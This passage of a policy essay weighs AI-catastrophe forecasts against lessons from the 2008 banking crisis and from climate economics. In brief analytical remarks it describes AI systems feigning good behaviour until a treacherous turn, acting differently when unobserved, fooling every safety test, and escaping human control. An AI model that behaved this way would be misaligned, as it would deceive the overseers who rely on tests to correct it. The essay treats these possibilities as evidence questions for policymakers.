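A sceptic can fairly object that no calm data could ever count against the forecast if we discount low unemployment because the losses come later, good behaviour because the system may be pretending, and improving measures because they may be the wrong ones. A forecaster could then be wrong for decades without having to admit it.

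The complaint is right about forecasts that have no dates or probabilities. "AI will eventually escape human control" is compatible with any number of quiet years, so they are no evidence against it. This is a defect in the forecast, which also gives a legislator little reason to act this year rather than in 20 years. Forecasters can fix this by stating in advance what they expect to see, by when, and how confident they are.

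Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a disaster by the end of 2028, a 30% chance of one later, and a 20% chance that it never happens. If no disaster has happened by the end of 2028, the forecaster's total probability of one should fall from 80% to 60%. The forecaster can legitimately move the expected date back, but needs to point to new evidence to justify keeping the total at 80%.

The AI Futures Project has mostly met this standard. It published an unflattering grade for its own 2025 predictions, then shortened its forecasts when progress sped up. These revisions show that the forecasts are unreliable, but also that they can change in either direction in response to evidence. A group that had only predicted "fast progress soon" could have called both results a success.

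The group's current forecast will be just as easy to check. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose a reader takes the midpoint, 50%, and trusts the group exactly as much as a rival forecaster who says 2%. The reader's trust in the group should fall from a half to about a third if such AI has not arrived by January 2028, and rise to about 96% if it has. A quiet 2027 would therefore be real but modest evidence against the group, because the group had given that outcome about even odds.

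Forecasts of a treacherous turn are harder to test because they predict good behaviour until the turn, but their assumptions have consequences that people can check. For example, they assume that systems keep the same goals across situations and behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. If better tests still found neither in much more capable models, the case for expecting treachery would weaken, although a system that could fool every test would remain possible. Policymakers can reasonably give that possibility some weight, but should be wary of anyone whose whole case rests on it.

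People who expect the calm to last should also make checkable predictions. A claim that organisations will adopt AI slowly is as hard to refute as a claim of eventual disaster unless it specifies how fast adoption would have to be to prove it wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan's plan to repeat their test of open-ended AI research with newer models is useful because it could provide early evidence. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, that will count against slow change well before faster change shows up in the unemployment rate.

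## Do warnings come in time? The record of financial regulation

Banking has a longer record than AI for testing whether warnings come before harm. It has had many crises, and regulators have kept detailed accounts of what they knew beforehand and what they did about it. The 2008 financial crisis is the best documented, and almost every common measure looked good shortly before it.

### The calm before 2008

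The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects depositors when an American bank fails, and supervises many of the smaller banks. According to the FDIC's *Crisis and Response*, none of the banks it insures failed between mid-2004 and early February 2007. Brookings' *When no banks are failing, you've got a silent canary* puts this stretch at 32 months, the longest since the FDIC was created in 1933. The next longest lasted 20 months, around the end of the Second World War. At the end of 2006, 50 of 8,681 insured banks were on the FDIC's list of problem banks, the smallest share in data going back to 1980.

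Financial markets were calm too. The VIX, an index based on option prices, measures how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next month. On January 24, 2007, it fell to 9.89 (Convex Trade, *VIX Index in 2007*), about half its historical average of about 20 (Fox Business, *Wall Street's 'fear Gauge'--the VIX--just Logged Its Second-lowest Close In History*, 2017).

Officials took the calm as a sign of strength. Banks had been selling a wide range of other investors the risk that borrowers would default, and the International Monetary Fund's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006) reports that IMF directors thought this had made the system "more resilient and stable". The IMF's main report that April gave "fewer bank failures" as a sign of the improvement, in a passage quoted in Club Troppo's *A couple of quotes* (2010). When the IMF launched the report, it said the near-term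 outlook for stability was "as good as it gets", according to its *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006).

The same IMF directors noted that the new markets had never gone through a severe downturn, and that nobody had good data on where the risk had ended up. They also thought that subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) might be the main concern in the mortgage market. But most of them expected the system to cope.

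From 2008 to 2013, 489 banks failed. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*, the FDIC's outgoing chairman estimates the wider damage at almost nine million lost jobs and $10–15 trillion in lost output.

Bank failures are a lagging indicator because a bank usually fails only after its borrowers have stopped paying. While house prices were rising, borrowers who ran short of money could sell the house or take out a bigger loan, so few of them defaulted. The boom therefore kept losses low even as it made loans riskier.

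Some leading indicators did move. Subprime loans grew from 8.2% of new mortgages in 2003 to 23.5% in 2006. In February 2007, the FDIC press release *Insured Banks and Thrifts Report Record Earnings in 2006* (2007) announced the sixth record year in a row for bank profits. It also reported that seriously overdue home loans had risen by 15.6% in a single quarter, after a 5.2% rise the quarter before. Problems with subprime lending had already appeared on a smaller scale by 2000, when the FDIC estimated that about 140 banks had significant subprime exposure. These were just over 1% of all banks but nearly 20% of the problem banks.

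Brookings goes further and argues that regulators should worry whenever no banks fail, because in a competitive market some lenders ought to misjudge their risks. If none fail, everyone may be making the same mistake. The record only partly supports this. Brookings lists five earlier stretches of at least a year without a failure, and none was soon followed by a crisis like that of 2008, though most date from the 1950s and 1960s, when the law kept banks from competing across state lines. No bank failed in 2018 (The D&O Diary, 2019), and the VIX had closed below 10 on 52 days in 2017, compared with four in 2006 and 2007 together (Macroption, *VIX All-Time Lows and Sub-10 Days Overview*). Three very large American banks did fail in 2023, but that was five years after the calm of 2017 and 2018 would have led a regulator to expect a crisis.

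### Rajan's warning and its reception

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the best-known warning on August 27, 2005, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The audience was unreceptive because the conference celebrated the career of Alan Greenspan, the outgoing chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that investment managers have a reason to take "tail" risks, which pay a little most of the time and lose a lot on rare occasions. Managers' pay rises steeply when they do well and falls only mildly when they do badly, and clients compare them with their rivals. His example was a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. If such a guarantee earns 2 a year but has a 5% chance each year of costing 50, the manager loses 0.5 a year on average. Yet about 60% of managers who sold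 one every year would go ten years without a payout, and would seem to earn a steady profit without risk.

Managers also have a reason to copy one another, because a loss that everybody suffers does little harm to anyone's reputation. Banks had supplied cash to markets in earlier panics, but they had come to rely on those markets to hedge their own risks. Rajan warned that "the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk". He concluded that a "catastrophic meltdown" might have become more likely, though the probability was still small, and that nobody would know until something tested the system.

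Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He pointed out that output and inflation in rich countries had varied much less over the past twenty years, a change economists called the "great moderation". Asset prices had not become clearly more volatile, and option prices suggested that investors expected the calm to last. He also cited a real test in 2001–03, when share prices fell sharply and defaults rose but lenders did not cut off credit. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was harsher and told the conference that he found the basic premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

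Option prices could not settle the argument, because they reflect what investors expect, and Rajan had argued that investors had reasons to neglect rare disasters. The experience of 2001–03 was better evidence, but Rajan had already questioned such evidence by asking whether earlier shocks had been "in the right places". A shock to credit might do more damage than a shock to shares, and the crisis that began in 2007 was a shock to credit.

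But Rajan gave no date and did not identify subprime mortgages as the likely trigger, so a regulator could not have turned his speech directly into an order to banks. He proposed modest remedies, such as requiring top managers to keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left. Kohn expected firms to evade such rules, and cited a 1993 tax change on executive pay that had encouraged companies to switch to stock options, with bad results. Nobody can say whether Rajan's proposal would have made the crisis milder, but it would have done little harm if he had been wrong.

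General unease was fairly common by then. Greenspan himself told the same conference that long periods in which investors demand little extra return for risk tend to end badly (quoted by Econlib). In 2006 the Bank of Canada's *Developments and Trends* noted that volatility was historically low and that a sharper rise could make investors reassess risk abruptly.

### Eighteen months from memo to guidance

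The FDIC's own staff had given a more specific warning five months before Rajan's speech. In March 2005 they told the agency's risk committee that house prices in expensive cities were rising much faster than incomes, and that subprime loans, loans with low initial payments and purchases by investors made up a growing share of mortgage lending. They wrote that the boom "could very well result in a systemic bust" if credit or the economy worsened. (An FDIC publication a year earlier, using data through 2003, had concluded that a national housing bubble was unlikely.)

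The staff recommended more research, guidance for banks and examiners, and public communication. House prices peaked in the summer of 2006. That September, 18 months after the memo, the FDIC and the other federal banking agencies published guidance on risky mortgages. Guidance on commercial property loans followed in December.

The FDIC's history of the crisis gives some reasons for the delay. Spotting a risk is much easier than getting several agencies to agree on a response, and agencies that try to curb a profitable practice usually meet strong resistance. Guidance on subprime lending in 1999 and 2001 had already drawn severe criticism for being too restrictive. Many of the riskiest loans also came from lenders that were not banks, so bank supervisors could not easily see how far builders and small banks depended on them.

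Good times had also made supervision lighter. In 2002 the FDIC aimed to cut the time it spent examining small, well-rated banks by 20%, and it later asked for a further cut of 10% to 20%. It ranked its regional offices partly on how much time they saved. The agency dropped its streamlined examinations in 2008, partly because some had become less rigorous than it intended.

In the example decision at the start, *p* was the chance of getting no usable warning before the harm. The FDIC's experience suggests that *p* depends on the regulator as well as on the danger. The warning came more than two years before the crisis, early enough for an agency that could act within six months, but it was of little use because the first response took 18 months and consisted of advice.

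### Why calm can create danger

Calm can create risk as well as hide it. The American economist Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) argued that calm changes how people borrow, and so causes the next crisis.

Minsky distinguished three kinds of borrower. Take a landlord who collects 100 a year in rent. If interest and repayments together come to 80, the rent covers both, and Minsky called this hedge finance. If interest alone is 80, the landlord can pay it but will need a new loan when the old one falls due, and this is speculative finance. If interest is 120, the landlord can keep going only by borrowing more or selling the property at a higher price. Minsky called this Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi.

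After a crash, lenders insist on hedge finance. As years pass without defaults, they come to see their caution as lost profit and start lending to speculative and Ponzi borrowers too. Eventually a small rise in interest rates or a pause in price growth leaves many borrowers unable to pay, and their forced sales push prices down. Many subprime mortgages were close to Ponzi finance, because the borrowers could afford them only if rising house prices let them refinance. Minsky's account explains why a boom becomes fragile, but it can't be used to predict when the boom will end.

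Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov built a formal model of a similar process in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). They call their result the "volatility paradox". When shocks from outside the financial system become smaller, banks borrow more. Any loss then forces them to sell more assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. The system can therefore remain as dangerous as before, or become more dangerous, even though the outside shocks are smaller.

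Suppose a bank borrows as much as it can while still able to survive the worst loss it considers plausible. If that loss is 10% of its assets, it can hold assets worth 10 times its capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. This is a leverage of 10 to 1. After some calm years, the bank decides that the worst plausible loss is 4%, so it borrows more until its assets are 25 times its capital. A 5% loss, which would have wiped out half of its capital before, would now exceed its capital by a quarter and leave it insolvent. At the end of 2007, the five largest US investment banks had leverage above 40 to 1 on one measure.

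The bankers in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model fully understand the risks, unlike Minsky's lenders, who become careless. They borrow too much because each ignores the losses that their own forced sales would cause at other banks, so publishing better risk data would not solve the problem.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm comes before crises, using data on up to 60 countries and 211 years. According to CXO Advisory's *Market Volatility as Crisis Predictor*, which summarizes their 2016 draft, they measured each year's volatility by how much monthly share returns varied, estimated its slow-moving trend, and examined years above and below the trend separately.

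Danielsson and colleagues found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, including in data they had not used to fit their model. The level of volatility did not predict crises. Credit and leverage grew after the calm periods, as Minsky would have expected. In the 2016 draft, the effect was stronger where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated.

Even a good predictor of a rare event can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crisis starts in 4% of years, and that a warning comes before 60% of crises but also in 20% of other years. The chance of a crisis after a warning is then about 11%. This is nearly three times the usual risk, so the warnings are useful, even though eight out of nine are false. What a regulator should do after a warning depends on how much the response would cost.

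### A buffer that grows with credit

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, designed a requirement that tightens gradually, called the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up this extra layer of capital when lending grows unusually fast. Regulators can cancel the requirement in a downturn so that banks absorb losses instead of cutting loans. The committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how regulators should use it.

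The starting point is the ratio of a country's private credit to its GDP. The "gap" *G* is the number of percentage points by which this ratio exceeds its long-run trend. If *G* is 2 or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. In between, it is

2.5% × (*G* − 2) / 8.

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, for example, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with $400 billion of those assets would need another $5 billion of capital. The rule requires little extra capital when the gap is only slightly above the threshold, whereas many AI safety policies use a single threshold that triggers a full response.

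The trend is hard to estimate in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, reconstructed the gap that US officials would have seen each quarter and compared it with the gap calculated later from all the data. The revisions were about as large as the gap. They arose mostly because nobody can tell where a trend is heading until more data arrive, and hardly any came from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. For example, if officials put the trend at 150% and the gap at 6 points, and later data move that quarter's trend up to 155%, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the buffer should have been zero.

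Edge and Meisenzahl found two quarters, at the end of 2001 and in spring 2003, when the real-time gap would have triggered a buffer but the final gap would not. Raising capital requirements then would have further slowed an economy recovering from a recession. They estimate that banks might have lent much less, although loan rates would have risen only modestly.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a set of questions and answers from the same debate, accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but finds it a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. Both findings can be true, because an early estimate of the gap can differ a lot from the final one and still tend to be high before crises. Even so, officials need other evidence to decide whether a particular alarm is real, especially in countries where credit is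 growing quickly because more people are getting access to banks.

Switzerland was the first country to activate the buffer, in 2013, but only for home loans. Norway, Sweden, Hong Kong and Britain later introduced general buffers. The United States adopted the rule, but its buffer was still at zero when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, now also provides guidance on buffers for single sectors, which let a regulator respond to a property boom without raising requirements on every loan.

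A growing number of regulators no longer wait for the signal before requiring banks to build a capital buffer. According to Mondo Visione's *Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report* (2024), they set a "positive neutral" buffer, which is above zero even when they judge risks to be neither subdued nor elevated. They do this partly because capital takes time to build, and banks normally get a year's notice of an increase. They also do it because some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The pandemic did not follow a lending boom, but the Bank of England could cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 because it had already built one. British credit had been well below its long-run trend in the years before, so under the formula alone there would have been no buffer to release.

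This moves part of the way from a threshold rule to acting first. Banks hold somewhat more capital than they need in most years so that regulators can depend less on a signal they don't fully trust. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* leaves the choice to each country and takes no position on whether the approach is good.

### Sweden's early tightening

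Sweden is the standard example of why acting against every boom would be a mistake. Its central bank, the Riksbank, raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 2% between July 2010 and July 2011, partly because it was worried about household debt. Lars Svensson, an economist and then a deputy governor of the bank, voted for lower rates and left in 2013. Inflation fell to around zero, against a target of 2%, and unemployment stayed high. The Riksbank then cut its rate to zero in 2014 and below zero in 2015.

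Svensson later compared the harms and benefits of raising interest rates to prevent a crisis. If higher rates add half a percentage point to unemployment for two years, and a crisis would add five points for two years, raising rates is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crisis by at least ten percentage points. Svensson's estimates of the reduction were well under one point. He also pointed out that higher rates can make a crisis worse if it comes anyway, because the economy is already weak. Higher rates may not even reduce the burden of debt, since they slow the growth of incomes and prices while most existing mortgages stay the same size.

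Economists who favour earlier tightening reply that some crises do permanent damage, and that a central bank should restrain debt steadily over many years, which would have a larger effect than one temporary rate increase. Sweden had no banking crisis in the following decade, but this does not prove that the boom was harmless. Swedish regulators also limited the size of new mortgages in 2010 and later raised banks' capital requirements, and these measures may have helped prevent a crisis.

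Svensson's case is strongest against using interest rates, because they affect every borrower in the country. Edge and Meisenzahl found that a buffer imposed by mistake would raise loan rates only modestly, which suggests that regulators can tolerate more false alarms when they use a narrower tool.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The clearest parallel with AI is the delay between warning and action. The FDIC already had examiners, legal powers and quarterly data from every insured bank, and it still took 18 months to issue guidance. Regulators of frontier AI mostly have none of these, so they seem unlikely to respond faster unless they get powers and staff beforehand.

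Calm could also increase risk in AI, much as it does in banking. A company whose AI agents have caused no trouble for a year has a reason to give them access to more systems and check their work less often, which would be the equivalent of extra borrowing. Each such company may ignore the harm its agents could do to others. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has tested it across many companies as Danielsson and colleagues tested the banking effect across countries. A regulator could test it by collecting figures on the permissions companies give to agents and on how much human review remains. These figures might serve as leading indicators, as subprime lending could have.

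The positive neutral buffer also has a fairly direct counterpart in AI governance. Developers could maintain basic security and outside testing at all times and add stricter measures when signals worsen, instead of waiting for a threshold before starting any safeguards.

Calibration carries over from finance to AI much less well. If crises start in 4% of years, 1,000 years of data pooled across countries would include about 40 crises, enough to compare signals and count false alarms. AI has had no catastrophe, and its most capable systems have existed for only a few years. According to a Federal Reserve note (2018), anyone can find a measure that would have predicted the 2008 crisis, because in hindsight there are many measures to choose from and only one event to fit. A threshold for AI based only on the Hugging Face break-in would have the same weakness.

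AI and finance also differ in the prospects for recovery. In October 2008 the US government put capital into banks and guaranteed much of their debt, which helped calm the panic, and the economy grew again after a long and painful recession. A similar rescue might be possible after some AI harms, such as a large cyberattack, but not after a permanent loss of human control.

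## Which mistake is harder to undo? The record of climate policy

Governments cannot rescue the climate as they rescued the banks in 2008. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, estimated that 15–40% of emitted carbon dioxide (CO₂) stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. But money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered either if the cuts turn out to be unnecessary. Economists have argued for decades about which loss should count for more while the size of the damage is uncertain.

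### Cut now or cut later

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, compared different routes to the same final concentration of CO₂. Emissions could keep rising as usual for some years and still meet the target if they then fell more steeply. They expected this to be cheaper because companies could replace power plants when they wore out instead of scrapping them early, later technology would be better, and money not yet spent on cuts could earn a return. Oceans and forests would also have longer to absorb the early emissions. Wigley and colleagues warned that this did not justify doing nothing, because steep cuts later would require research and planning beforehand.

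The plan depended on later governments making those cuts. Instead, yearly CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 24 billion tonnes in 1996 to about 37 billion in 2024. Delay also made later cuts harder, because a coal plant built in 1996 can run for 40 years.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, also favoured starting slowly. He proposed a "policy ramp", a carbon tax that starts low and rises over the century. The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, called for large cuts in emissions at once. Stern estimated that these would cost about 1% of world output a year, while unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing 5% to 20% of output every year.

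Much of this disagreement came from the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. At 3%, for example, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today, as *Debating Climate Economics* explains. Economists usually build the rate from the formula

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *ρ* is how much less each year counts than the one before, merely because it is later, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how much less an extra pound is worth to richer people. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they are born later, so he set *ρ* at 0.1%, which allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. With *η* = 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted a rate close to what investors earn. His values were roughly *ρ* = 1.5%, *η* = 2 and *g* = 2%, which give a rate of 5.5%.

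Damage of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's discount rate and about £4,700 at Nordhaus's. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) put Stern's discounting into his own model, and the best carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon. He concluded that Stern's case for immediate action depended "decisively" on the near-zero time discount rate, together with the choice of *η*.

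A higher discount rate can also support Stern's conclusion. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) point out that clean water, forests and other things that markets don't price well will become scarcer as manufactured goods become more plentiful, so their relative value should rise. If that value rises by 3% a year, a 5.5% discount rate works like one of about 2.4%. The £1 million loss is then worth about £91,000 today instead of £4,700.

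Discounting matters much less for the AI dangers that forecasters expect soon than for climate change. A harm valued at 100 in five years is valued at 93 today at Stern's discount rate and 77 at Nordhaus's. That difference is far too small to explain why people disagree about AI policy. Discounting would matter more for a permanent harm, because the losses would continue for centuries.

### Emissions and sunk costs

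A result from 1974 seems to favour early action. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. Suppose the dam is worth 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. The unspoilt valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 4 or 14 in the second, with equal probability. Building now yields 11, and promising never to build yields 9 on average, so a planner who sees only these two choices builds the dam.

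The planner could also wait. After one period, the planner will know what the valley is worth, and will build if it is worth 4 and preserve it if it is worth 14. Waiting yields 10 half the time and 14 the other half, an average of 12. The information is worth 2, because a planner who waited but learned nothing would build the dam and get 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this gain the "quasi-option value". It exceeds the 1 lost by delay. The planner should keep the valley, because it can still be dammed later but can't be restored once flooded.

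For climate policy, emitting CO₂ looks like flooding the valley. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows why the comparison is incomplete. If a government makes power companies install equipment to clean their emissions, they can't get the money back when the pollution proves harmless. This is a reason to wait. Pollution that stays in the air is a reason to act sooner, and the two pull in opposite directions. (Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption includes the equivalent of lasting pollution, in sectors that can't switch back, but no sunk cost of restraint.)

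In one version of Pindyck's model, a government chooses when to end emissions permanently, at a cost it can never recover. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts up or down unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act once the expected benefits of ending emissions equal the cost. With uncertainty, the harm has to reach a level higher by the factor

*γ* / (*γ* − 1),

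where *γ* is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4% and no expected trend in the harm, yearly swings of about 10% in the harm give a factor of 1.4, and swings of 20% give a factor of 2. The government should then wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary calculation would require. But the level also depends on how long pollution lasts. If pollution never decays, instead of decaying by 4% a year, the level is half as high. In this example the two effects happen to cancel.

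The example exaggerates the case for waiting because the government commits to the whole cost on the first day. A subsidy or a testing rule that officials can end next year has a much smaller sunk cost, so there is less to gain by delaying it.

### Learning can favour delay

The speed of learning also matters, though its effect is less obvious than the dam example suggests. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) weighs the case for emitting less now, because the damage may be permanent, against the case for investing less in pollution control, because the investment may be wasted. In an earlier model by Kolstad, which Pindyck describes, faster learning favours lower emissions today if pollution control has no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can favour either lower or higher emissions today.

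Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the answer can also depend on people's attitude to risk. A society that expects to learn more can save effort by waiting, then matching its emissions cuts to the danger it discovers. But bad news might then force very deep cuts, so a cautious society would cut somewhat more now. In their model, the prospect of learning favours more early prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain.

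For the type of utility function most climate economists use, risk aversion at consumption *c* is *η*/*c* and prudence is (*η* + 1)/*c*. The condition is therefore *η* + 1 > 2*η*, or *η* < 1. At Stern's value of 1, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much early prevention society would want. At Nordhaus's value of 2, it reduces that amount, though some early prevention may still be worthwhile.

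*Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) accordingly judges that the general advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis". The 1974 result still holds for decisions like the dam, where only one choice is irreversible. Publishing the weights of a frontier AI model is a fairly similar decision. Licensing AI developers is a harder case because it can also have permanent effects, both on how engineers design products and through the benefits lost while products wait for a licence. Economic theory alone isn't enough to decide whether to introduce licensing early.

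### When the worst case has no known limit

The losses discussed so far have been finite and fairly well defined, but Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought the main economic problem of climate change was that its possible losses are not. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents what he calls the "dismal theorem". People learn the probability of ordinary outcomes by observing many of them, but they can't learn much from any amount of past data about extreme outcomes nobody has seen. As disasters get worse, their probability may fall more slowly than their harm rises. The expected loss then has no limit, and cost-benefit analysis stops giving a usable answer.

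For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1, a 1% chance of losing 10, a 0.1% chance of losing 100, and so on. Each step adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the loss rises only fivefold at each step, the total never exceeds 0.2, and an analyst can safely ignore the least likely cases.

An analyst can always avoid an infinite result by capping the worst possible loss. Weitzman replied that the result then depends mostly on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, though he called such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

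Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that economists should take extreme outcomes seriously but thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, and no society behaves this way. He also argues that evidence can limit the worst case. From 400,000 years of temperature and CO₂ records in Antarctic ice, he inferred that doubling CO₂ is very unlikely to cause more than about 12°C of warming. The theorem also leaves out what policy can do, though the size of the worst asteroids shouldn't affect a government's decision if no policy could stop them.

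Later research has moved closer to Nordhaus's view of the temperature limit. In 2021 the IPCC gave 2–5°C as the "very likely" range of warming from a doubling of CO₂, although its measure leaves out some slow feedbacks that Weitzman included. Nordhaus also studied output collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found that the largest were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally find. This evidence is weaker because a country can get food and loans from abroad during a collapse, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed.

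Some economists still think models like Nordhaus's leave out too much. In an article quoted by The Intercept, Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor call them "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk". Nordhaus wrote in 2010 that concern about extreme outcomes, abrupt climate changes and Stern's longer view had "upended the earlier relatively relaxed stance on climate policy".

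His list of other possible catastrophes includes "robotic enslavement". Weitzman's problem is probably worse for AI, which has no equivalent of the ice record to limit estimates of the worst case. But Nordhaus's point about policy also applies to AI. A large imagined harm supports a particular rule only to the extent that the rule would make it less likely.

### Slower warming from 1998 to 2012

Climate policy also provides a well-studied case of calm data that seemed to contradict a forecast. In 2013 the IPCC reported that the Earth's surface had warmed by 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951. Of the 114 model runs it examined, 111 showed faster warming over those years than thermometers recorded.

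Opponents of climate policy had been pointing to the slowdown for years. In April 2006, the geologist Bob Carter wrote in Britain's *Daily Telegraph* that global warming had stopped in 1998.

The data did not support that. The IPCC's uncertainty range for the 1998–2012 trend ran from −0.05 to 0.15°C per decade, which includes both no warming and the full long-run rate. The trend also started in an unusually hot year, because 1998 had a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. In the same report, the 15-year trend starting in 1996 was 0.14°C per decade, nearly three times the trend starting in 1998. Meanwhile the oceans, which take up more than 90% of the extra heat, kept warming.

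Part of the slowdown in warming came from the measurements. Buoys, which give slightly cooler readings than ships, were supplying a growing share of ocean data. When Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US government's climate agency, NOAA, corrected for this and other biases in 2015, their estimate of the 1998–2012 warming trend roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09°C per decade. Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, responded by subpoenaing the scientists' internal communications. Other researchers later confirmed the ocean correction with independent data.

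Some climate scientists, including John Fyfe and colleagues in 2016, maintained that warming had slowed for a while. The IPCC's 2021 report similarly concluded that natural variation, together with changes in solar and volcanic activity, had temporarily offset part of the human-caused warming. By then, temperatures had set new records in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

The forecasts had done quite well. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others had assumed the wrong emissions, and when the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, overestimated warming by about 50%, mostly because he expected higher greenhouse gas emissions than occurred.

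AI forecasters could use the same check. A forecast that AI will speed up its own development combines a guess about inputs, such as computing power and spending, with a theory of what those inputs produce. If progress is slow and spending has fallen short, the theory may still be right, but slow progress when the inputs have arrived on schedule is evidence against it. Publishing both parts of the forecast makes these cases much easier to tell apart. The slowdown in warming also shows that measuring from a peak can mislead, which can happen with AI when the starting point is one unusually strong model.

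### Cheap solar panels and unbuilt carbon capture plants

One argument for delay in 1996 was that clean technology would be cheaper later. It did get cheaper, and the price of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 89% between 2009 and 2019, according to Max Roser of the research site Our World in Data. But many early climate models treated such progress as a result of time passing, when much of solar power's progress came from people buying panels.

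The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total amount ever installed has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut a $100 price to about $11. If every country had waited for the $11 panel, there would have been few doublings and the price would have stayed much higher.

This pattern does not prove that deployment lowered the price, because scientific knowledge grew at the same time as installations. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, separated the causes by calculating how much each change in design and manufacturing saved. Panel costs fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and the researchers attribute roughly 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market. One of the most important was Germany's, which from 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their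 electricity for 20 years. German taxpayers are still paying for some of the most expensive early panels, the kind of sunk cost that worried Kolstad, while the whole world benefits from the lower prices.

Other early spending achieved very little. From 2009 the US Department of Energy funded projects to capture CO₂ from coal plants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2021 that the department had spent about $684 million on eight coal projects, only one of which operated. That plant, Petra Nova in Texas, shut down in 2020 when low oil prices made it uneconomic, and restarted in 2023. About $472 million went to four plants that were never built. The auditors found that the department had rushed its negotiations with applicants and had bypassed its own cost controls on senior officials' instructions.

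The $684 million is gone, but the department could stop paying when projects failed, which limited the loss. Unit size also helps explain the different results. Factories made solar panels by the million and could keep improving them, whereas each capture plant was a huge project with its own design. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer many small units to a few large ones.

Early AI rules might likewise make later ones cheaper. If a law required outside testing of frontier models, more companies would offer it, and the tests would probably improve with practice. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it may be weaker than it was for solar panels, because a panel does the same job every year while testers face a new and more capable model every few months.

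### Where AI differs from the climate

The physics of warming was largely known before the policy debate began. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a doubling of CO₂ would heat the Earth, and his answer was only somewhat too high. This early understanding of the physics is a large part of why the projections Hausfather and colleagues checked were so accurate. No equation links the computing power behind an AI model to the chance that people lose control of it, so the success of climate models gives little reason to trust or distrust forecasts of AI catastrophe.

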